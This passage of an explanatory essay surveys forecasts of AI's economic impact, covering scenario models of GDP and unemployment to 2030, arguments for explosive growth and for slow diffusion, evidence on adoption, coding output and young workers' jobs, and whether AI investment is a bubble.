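Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed attempt so far to compare low and high expectations in one model. It sets out three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 and attaches no probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026.

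Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff do cognitive work and make up 62 percent of employment. Everyone else, from builders to care workers, does work that AI doesn't directly affect before 2030. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the example above.

The gain in productivity again comes from a multiplication based on Hulten's theorem:

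rise in TFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of national income, m is the share of all labour tasks that AI can affect, and d is how often people use AI when they do those tasks. The productivity gain from each use is a, measured as a logarithm, so 0.45 means 57 percent more output for the same cost. At the start of 2030 in the substantial scenario, m is 0.30, d is 0.40 and a is 0.45. Multiplying these three numbers together and then by 0.6 gives a TFP gain of about 3 percent.

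GDP rises by more than this because AI also needs capital. When AI replaces a worker outright, the worker's wage becomes income for whoever owns the computers, and firms want more computers. Some displaced workers then look for jobs in the other group of occupations. Unemployment rises because this takes time and wages in cognitive work fall too slowly to keep everyone employed.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI helped with or performed about 1.4 percent of all work, but they differ greatly by the start of 2030.

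| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with or by AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
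| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, with AI involved in 4 percent of work instead of 4.6 percent and a similar saving on each task. The main difference is that AI reaches that share by 2030 instead of over ten years. The extreme scenario requires AI's share of work to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. In that scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, and the owners of capital receive all of the gain.

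Faster research contributes little to growth, even in the extreme scenario, where the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. This is partly because Korinek and colleagues' model assumes that research still needs physical work, that new ideas take decades to have their full effect, and that discoveries do not improve AI itself. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the scenarios, describes self-improving AI as the likely driver of the extreme case, but the model includes its effects only through the assumed productivity gain from each use of AI. Korinek and colleagues say their figures for innovation are probably a lower bound.

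The results also depend on how quickly the economy can add capital such as data centres. If capital is slower to expand, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent below its no-AI level instead of 10 percent above it. The initial labour share is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use the conventional 60 percent, but *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

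The paper includes an August 2026 survey of 10,980 US adults by the polling company Morning Consult. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do.

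Korinek and colleagues fed each person's answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the answers implied GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suit it. The GDP figures come from only the 3,259 people who answered every question. Most of them have no special knowledge of AI, so the survey is better evidence of what the public expects than of what will happen.

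Anthropic has a commercial interest in the paper's subject. It went public about two months after the paper appeared, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*. In its filing, the company heavily implied that it could sell into a market worth $40 trillion a year, a figure based on the economic value of knowledge workers worldwide. Truthdig argues that forecasts like the extreme scenario help keep investors' money coming. That interest is a good reason to examine the paper's assumptions closely and to be especially wary of treating the extreme scenario as a prediction. But the paper also includes a scenario in which AI hardly matters, and anyone can change the inputs in a public version of the model.

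Truthdig also quotes economists who think the scenarios make no sense. Servaas Storm, of Delft University of Technology, calculates that the extreme scenario would require productivity to grow by more than 9 percent a year, and calls this impossible because it has never happened. The lack of a precedent makes the scenario less likely, not impossible. Storm also asks who would buy all the extra output if more than one in nine US workers had no job, which is a harder objection to answer. Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, has made a similar point.

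Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this effect, along with recessions and financial crises. Workers' total income in the extreme scenario is about the same as it would have been without AI, so their spending would not necessarily collapse. But the extra output would be sold only if the owners of capital spent or invested most of their much larger incomes. If they were slow to do so, while laid-off office workers cut their spending immediately, there could be a recession instead of a boom.

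### The case for explosive growth

A growth rate of 15 percent would be unprecedented, yet some researchers expect much faster growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year, which would double output in under three years.

For most of the past 10,000 years, larger harvests fed more people, who produced more food and more inventions, so growth accelerated. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in output per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant since then. AI could restart the loop because firms can use their profits to buy more AI workers, whereas they can't use them to increase the human population.

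Suppose labour earns 60 percent of income and capital earns 40 percent. In a standard growth model, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 32 percent. The next doubling costs twice as much and raises output by the same percentage, so further investment gradually stops being worthwhile. If firms can use AI to double the workforce too, output doubles each time and the return on investment doesn't fall. New ideas raise output further, so doubling both machines and workers more than doubles output.

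Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give two more reasons to expect explosive growth: the AI workforce could expand very fast, and automating many tasks within a few years would itself produce a jump in output. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. That conclusion is fairly weak, since an outcome can be hard to rule out and still be unlikely.

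How fast such an economy would grow depends on how much it reinvests:

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Korinek and colleagues use figures for the US in which each dollar of capital produces about 29 cents of output a year and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year. An economy that invested half its output would need about 70 cents of output per dollar of capital to grow by 30 percent a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year once it had built the robots and factories.

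Very fast growth may not require full automation. In a simulation by the research organisation Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks, although growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them (Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*). This is fairly close to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI is involved in 30 percent of work and the economy grows by 15 percent. The larger uncertainty is how soon AI could do that much work.

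People close to the AI industry tend to expect double-digit growth soon. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas responded to such forecasts in a September 2026 essay, summarised in OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They think double-digit growth in rich countries is extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline.

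Growth in Korinek and colleagues' baseline would still be remarkable. US growth was 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. If the economy grew that fast every year, it would double in about 15 years, compared with 35 years at the 2 percent growth they assume without AI.

The two sides disagree about whether AI and robots will soon be able to do nearly all essential work, including the work hardest to automate. If so, machines can make more machines and growth can explode. If some essential work still needs people, the number of people limits output, however cheap everything else becomes. Coey attributes the disagreement to bottlenecks, while O'Neill and colleagues say it arises because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. Both explanations seem partly right, because AGI would remove many bottlenecks in office work but would not by itself build a house or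 approve a drug.

The two-group example shows how demanding the premise is. Growth of 30 percent a year for ten years would make the economy about 14 times larger. That is possible only if the tasks that AI does not improve make up no more than 7 percent of the economy at the start, or 27 percent if every displaced worker could move into them. Growth of 4.5 percent a year over the same period is possible even if AI leaves 64 percent of the economy unimproved and nobody changes jobs. These limits are too strict, because real bottlenecks would ease somewhat over a decade and firms would find ways around some of them. But 38 percent of US workers are outside the cognitive occupations, and robots still lag far behind people in most physical work. Moll and Imas therefore have the better case for the next ten years, though their argument is much weaker for the period after robots become cheap and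 capable.

Much smaller differences in growth also matter to governments. In February 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office included an AI productivity gain in its baseline forecast for the first time. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that policymakers are counting on such gains to offset the cost of trade and immigration restrictions, and that these restrictions will be far more expensive if the gains don't occur.

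### Medicine and other gains beyond GDP

For many people, the most attractive part of a good transformation is faster science, especially in medicine. Amodei has claimed that AI could achieve a century of scientific progress in a decade. But bottlenecks limit research too. AI would have to cut the time research takes by at least 90 percent, so it would probably have to shorten laboratory experiments and clinical trials as well as desk work.

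AI has already removed some very slow steps in research. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, can predict in seconds the shape of a protein that used to take years of laboratory work to determine. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, explains that AI does best when a problem has too many possibilities to check one by one, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data. Searching for a promising drug among some 10^60 possible molecules suits AI well. Deciding which disease mechanism to target suits it less well, and finding out whether a drug is safe still means giving it to patients and waiting. AI could save time in trials indirectly if better drug candidates meant fewer failures.

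Whether AI speeds up research also affects how long any economic boom lasts. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare inventions like the light bulb with those like the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but growth returned to normal once everyone had one. The microscope helped scientists make further discoveries, so its effects on growth lasted longer. An AI that only writes emails faster would, like the light bulb, raise growth only until everyone was using it.

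GDP would measure some of these benefits poorly. A cheap cure for a common disease could reduce spending on health care while giving millions of people extra years of life. Korinek and colleagues also leave out the value of AI that people use at home, most of which GDP does not include.

GDP can also rise while people become worse off. Acemoglu cites a study in which people were willing to pay for Instagram and TikTok as long as others used them, but would have preferred that nobody did. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI appears to raise GDP by 2 percent through such products and the arms race between hackers and defenders, while welfare falls by 0.72 percent. O'Neill and colleagues add that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. More efficient technology would help, but people usually respond to it by producing and consuming more.

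Even large gains might not reach most people. In the extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off on average. Korinek and colleagues point out that no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

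## Why might AI take decades to change the economy?

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the share of work that involves AI grows about twentyfold in three and a half years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that an economy can change that fast, however good the technology is. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known argument that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as other powerful technologies did, through many slow decisions by people and organisations. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

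### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a new AI capability changes little until people use it. Before it is widely used, researchers have to invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. The table below follows Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*.

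| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much the product helps | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety concerns |
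| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

A model can do well on a test and still make a poor product. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering bar exam questions. Developers often learn where a product fails only by letting people use it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each improvement worked on real roads before they could safely move the cars to harder ones. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that this causes delays because developers have to wait for data from real use and people may be reluctant to be test subjects.

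Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations have good reason to be cautious. A tool that the health-records company Epic built to predict sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

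Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict because it often needs many organisations to act together. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, even though the drawbacks are obvious. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast. Regulation or another outside constraint usually causes the remaining delays. Competition can also absorb the gains in law and science. For example, neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both use AI to write twice as many pages.

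Suppose invention takes 2 years, product development 3, early adoption 5 and adaptation 15. If the stages come one after another, the whole process takes 25 years. AI that made invention and product development instantaneous would only shorten it to 20. In practice the stages overlap, but the example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than most people about how fast capabilities improve. To counter them, a critic has to argue that AI can shorten adoption and adaptation too.

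### What the argument assumes about future AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new model's strength or weakness is not evidence for or against their view. They therefore found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. The world they describe has AI far more advanced than today's. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, even interprets an interview with Narayanan as describing AI systems that chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to.

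They deny that AI can become powerful simply by improving its own design. In their view, superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think few real tasks reward enormous amounts of calculation the way chess does. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also think that self-improving AI would still run into the same obstacles outside the laboratory. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is therefore a reason to be somewhat less confident in their thesis.

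Someone can accept the economic argument without accepting Kapoor and Narayanan's views on superintelligence. They wrote in May 2026 that slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm.

### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

The usual precedent for a long delay is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920.

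The economic historian Paul David (1990) explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* why electricity was slow to raise factory productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and owners had little reason to tear down an old one that still made money. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

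Economic statistics can make such a delay look worse than it is. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out that firms adopting a new technology spend heavily on training and on redesigning how they work. Statisticians count the cost of this effort but mostly leave what it creates out of measured output.

If a firm whose 100 employees make 100 units a day moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, output falls to 95. Productivity appears to have dropped by 5 percent, although the firm is building something valuable. If the new way of working later lets 100 people make 115 units, productivity appears to jump. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures once they counted the hidden investment that went with computers and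 software.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of weak productivity figures. But the figures would also be weak if AI were just not very useful, so the theory helps little unless researchers can also find the hidden investment.

### How widely and how deeply are people using AI?

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms about AI every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by autumn 2025 about 10 percent did. The bureau then changed the question to cover AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent, mostly because firms that used AI only for other work, such as marketing, could now answer yes. A chart that joins the two series therefore overstates how fast adoption grew. On the new question, the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months,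 according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2031. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so they could reach that point sooner. The survey also counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Large firms tend to adopt earlier, so the share of workers whose firm uses AI is higher than the share of firms that use it.

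Large companies are further along, but many cannot point to higher profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. These are companies' own assessments, and AI's effect on profit is hard to measure. Still, managers who have paid for a new technology usually have more reason to exaggerate its benefits than to hide them.

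The number of people who use AI is also a poor guide to how much they use it. A survey from August 2024 found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. If AI made each of those hours 25 percent more productive, labour productivity would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 percent. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as proof that people don't necessarily adopt a tool when it becomes available. Most of these figures are old, though, and agents have since become far more useful, particularly to programmers.

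### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for large effects, because programmers adopted AI early and much of their work is public. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about equally active a year earlier, before the newest tools were available.

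Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to code). But the gains shrank at each later step.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
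| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Someone still has to review the code, decide what to include and check that it works before a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, half the value used in the earlier two-group example. With an elasticity of 0.25 in that example, unlimited progress in one group would raise total output by only 26 percent instead of doubling it.

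The same pattern appears in app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are bad or people have trouble finding the good ones.

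This is strong evidence that faster coding does not translate directly into more useful software. It is weaker evidence about AI's total value to programmers, because the study leaves out software that companies build for their own use and cannot directly measure quality. The estimate for releases also comes from a minority of developers, since most had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted AI.

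Other studies found much less benefit from AI in coding. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. In the data they released in 2026, they estimated that this increased code contributions by only 3.6 percent. They first published their estimates in June 2025, when coding agents were new, and averaged over all developers instead of only the keenest adopters. A randomised trial from 2025 even found that AI made experienced developers 19 percent slower. The larger gains that Demirer and colleagues found for agents suggest that the tools have improved a good deal since then.

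### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

The most worrying employment figures are for people at the start of their careers. The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracked millions of workers by age and occupation, using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. The study's August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers.

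AI could plausibly cause this, because it is good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring and worse at what people learn on the job. But the cause could also be that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, or that interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Openings for programmers began to fall that year, before most firms had any AI to use. The Stanford team tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same firm, so a shock that hits everyone at a company equally cannot explain the gap. The gap could still arise if companies short of money stop hiring junior programmers before anyone else.

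In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their time on average, but those who used chatbots earned no more or less than before, and the study could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. However, it covered only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones.

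These results are compatible. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent fall in their employment would lower total employment by less than 0.4 percent, even if none of them found other work. Such a fall could be serious for new graduates but barely visible in national figures. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US unemployment was below 5 percent, and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

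Radiology shows why it is risky to predict job losses from AI's capabilities alone. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular task. He suggests a job may be more than a collection of tasks.

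### The case for faster diffusion

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replies that the boldest adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT today without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

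They also think that AI is much easier to fit into existing work than an electric motor was. People can instruct it in ordinary language, the way a lawyer instructs a paralegal. It runs on computers and phones they already own, and it can write some of the software needed to connect it to a firm's other systems. They also don't accept hours of use as a measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

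The data clearly support the claim about access. Generative AI reached 40 percent of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20 percent after three. But a computer cost thousands of dollars, and people can try a chatbot for free. Measured adoption also depends on what a survey counts as use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI for some task, such as transcribing notes, but only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

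Some evidence suggests that AI can do part of the integration itself. Demirer and colleagues predicted the effects of agents from those of autocomplete, assuming that agents also helped only with writing code. Agents raised the number of pull requests by much more than predicted, because they can also do some of the later steps. If they learn to review and test software reliably, the gap between code and releases should shrink.

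AI companies' revenue has also grown unusually fast, from almost nothing in 2022 to tens of billions of dollars a year. This shows that customers want the products and suggests that more than a few use them seriously. But that revenue is a cost to customers, and most companies in McKinsey's survey cannot yet identify any effect on their profits.

The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories adopt their own models almost immediately, so slow diffusion elsewhere would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The group expects the resulting AI to remove many of the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. It also questions whether AI must take decades to learn from the real world, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

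Much of the disagreement is about AI that doesn't exist yet. Firms have to reorganise around today's AI partly because it does some tasks brilliantly and fails at others. An AI that could do a remote employee's whole job would need much less reorganisation, because firms already know how to employ people. In a 2025 debate with Kapoor, summarised in dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* conceded that slow diffusion was plausible but thought it much more likely that such an AI would arrive soon. The evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view of slow diffusion for the systems that firms can buy now, but it is a much weaker guide to how quickly firms would adopt an AI that could replace a remote employee.

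### How to tell a delay from a small effect

Weak productivity growth in 2030 would not rule out large gains from AI later, since electricity took about 40 years to show its full effect. Comparing early and late adopters could show sooner whether such gains are coming. If they are, companies that reorganised around AI in 2025 should be outperforming similar companies by 2028, and their advantage should grow each year. If AI's effects are small, the early adopters will have spent more money for little benefit.

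New companies can also help show why change is slow, because they have no old ways of working to replace. Factories built for electricity could use it well from the start. If start-ups designed around AI can serve as many customers as older firms with a fraction of the staff, the older firms are probably slow to change. If the start-ups need nearly as many people, the limit is more likely to be AI itself or the other work that has to be done.

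If AI's effect on software is only delayed, releases should eventually catch up with the growth in code, and people should use the additional apps. McKinsey's figures are harder to interpret now because many companies have only just begun to scale up agents. But if most large companies have used agents for several years and the share reporting higher profits is still close to 37 percent, it will be hard to blame the delay on reorganisation.

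## Is the AI investment boom a bubble?

If large profits from AI take decades to arrive, many of today's investors will lose money, because the chips they paid for will be obsolete within a few years. This is one of the main reasons people ask whether the AI boom is a bubble. In a bubble, asset prices rise well above what the assets' future earnings can justify, because buyers expect to sell at a higher price.

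### Why bubbles are hard to identify

Nobody knows what the future earnings will be, and small disagreements about them can justify very different prices. A standard formula for the value of a share is:

share value = next year's payout / (return investors require − yearly growth of the payout)

Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and investors require a return of 9 percent a year. If the payout grows by 4 percent a year forever, the share is worth $100. At 6 percent growth it is worth $167, and at 2 percent it is worth $71. Investors whose growth forecasts differ by a couple of percentage points can therefore disagree about whether a price of $100 is a bargain or a bubble.

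Even a crash would not prove there had been a bubble, because share prices can also fall when interest rates rise. If higher rates lead investors to require a 10 percent return, the share with 4 percent growth falls from $100 to $83, even though their expectations for the company have not changed.

Warnings of a bubble are also a poor guide to when it will burst. In November 2026, researchers at London Business School and Cambridge published an analysis of about 486,000 Economist articles dating back to 1843. Their method put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97 percent. It also implied an average 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months of a reported bubble, but historically crashes followed only 5.7 percent of the time.

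People who call AI a bubble may mean that AI shares cost too much, that companies are building more data centres than customers will pay for, or that some borrowers cannot repay their debts. Any of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Microsoft or Alphabet could build far too many data centres and still repay every lender from the profits of its other businesses. A neocloud, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents out their computing power, could go bankrupt even with every chip rented if the income did not cover its interest.

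### How much profit does the spending require?

Suppose companies spend $800 billion on AI infrastructure in one year and want to earn 10 percent on it. Each year they need enough operating profit to recover both the money and the return before the equipment wears out. Operating profit here means revenue minus running costs such as staff and electricity, but before any charge for the equipment itself. With a required return r and a life of n years:

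yearly profit needed = spending × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

| How long the assets last | Operating profit needed each year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $322 billion |
| 5 years | $211 billion |
| 10 years | $130 billion |
| 30 years | $85 billion |

This is a simplification, because buildings and power supplies last much longer than chips. If 60 percent of the money went to equipment that lasted five years and the rest to assets that lasted twenty, the profit needed would fall from $211 billion to about $164 billion. But the table covers only one year of spending. Companies that spent $800 billion every year on assets with a five-year life would eventually need more than $1 trillion of operating profit a year.

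Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent AI developers, are still far from earning sums like these.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest reported operating result | Profit of nearly $1 billion (second quarter) | Steep loss (third quarter) |
| Computing commitments | $895 billion | About $750 billion |

The Anthropic figures come from its listing documents, as reported by Anews (2026) and, for the operating profit, by Hindustan Times in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Its revenue figure comes from The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, and the information on its commitments comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

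In the third quarter, the two companies together earned revenue at an annual rate of about $108 billion. That is only about half of the $211 billion, and most of the revenue goes toward costs. But hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, also earn income from AI infrastructure by using their chips to improve search and advertising, and by renting them to many other businesses.

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was also roughly 13 times its level a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure took 55 percent of revenue in the first half of the year, down from 201 percent a year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company's headline loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months is misleading, because about $72 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded when notes that investors could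 exchange for shares rose in value along with the company. The operating loss was $693 million.

OpenAI's growth has been less steady. It ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that this measure adds up active subscriptions and projects recent usage over a full year, so it exceeds the revenue a growing company has actually collected. By comparison, four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would be $40 billion. The November figure comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

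The two companies' commitments are similar in total, but OpenAI's are much larger relative to its revenue. If Anthropic paid its $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, or 1.3 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI has committed to its $750 billion by the end of the decade, an average of more than $180 billion a year, or nearly four times its annualized revenue. Some of these agreements depend on conditions such as suppliers delivering the capacity, so the final bills could be smaller. For that reason, The New York Times put Anthropic's agreements at up to $807 billion.

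Neither company is about to run out of money. Only about $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months, and it held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. The doubt is whether both can meet their commitments in later years, when they will have to pay mainly out of revenue they do not yet have.

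### Comparison with railways and the dot-com boom

AI investment amounts to 3.6 percent of US GDP, according to estimates published by The Wall Street Journal in September 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the railway projects of the 1800s and 1.1 percent for the internet build-out from 1996 to 2003. These comparisons are rough because figures for whole periods don't show the peak years, and GDP statistics for the nineteenth century are reconstructions.

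The AI boom is not necessarily a bubble just because it is large, since AI might earn enough to justify the investment. But AI investors have less time to earn a return than railway investors did. Track that carried few trains in its first decade could still make money in its third. In the table above, assets that last 30 years need to earn only $85 billion a year on $800 billion of spending, well under half of what assets that last five years need to earn.

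### How borrowing replaced cash

The hyperscalers paid for the first years of the build-out largely from their own profits, but have since turned to lenders. A Reuters analysis published by CNA on 2 December 2026 puts AI-related borrowing through bonds and similar debt at more than $500 billion for the year to date. Hyperscalers raised $279 billion of this, over 2.5 times as much as in all of 2025. Some of the rest was borrowed by companies set up to own a single data centre and repay lenders from its rent.

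Companies have also looked elsewhere for money. Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, and SpaceX agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

Neoclouds depend most on debt. CoreWeave, one of the largest, often borrows against its chips, which lenders can seize if it defaults. It expected to pay 7 to 7.5 percent interest on its next such loan, which would cover more than 90 percent of the related spending. Its unsecured bonds, which give lenders no claim on particular assets, yielded around 17.5 percent in early December.

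The safety of the cheaper loans depends on how fast chips lose value. Suppose a neocloud borrows $90 million at 7.25 percent to buy chips for $100 million, and repays in equal yearly instalments over five years. After two years it owes about $58 million. If the chips lose value evenly over five years, they are then worth $60 million, just enough to cover the debt. If the chips last only three years, they are worth $33 million, and the lender could lose $25 million. The loss could be larger in a downturn, when several neoclouds might have to sell chips at once.

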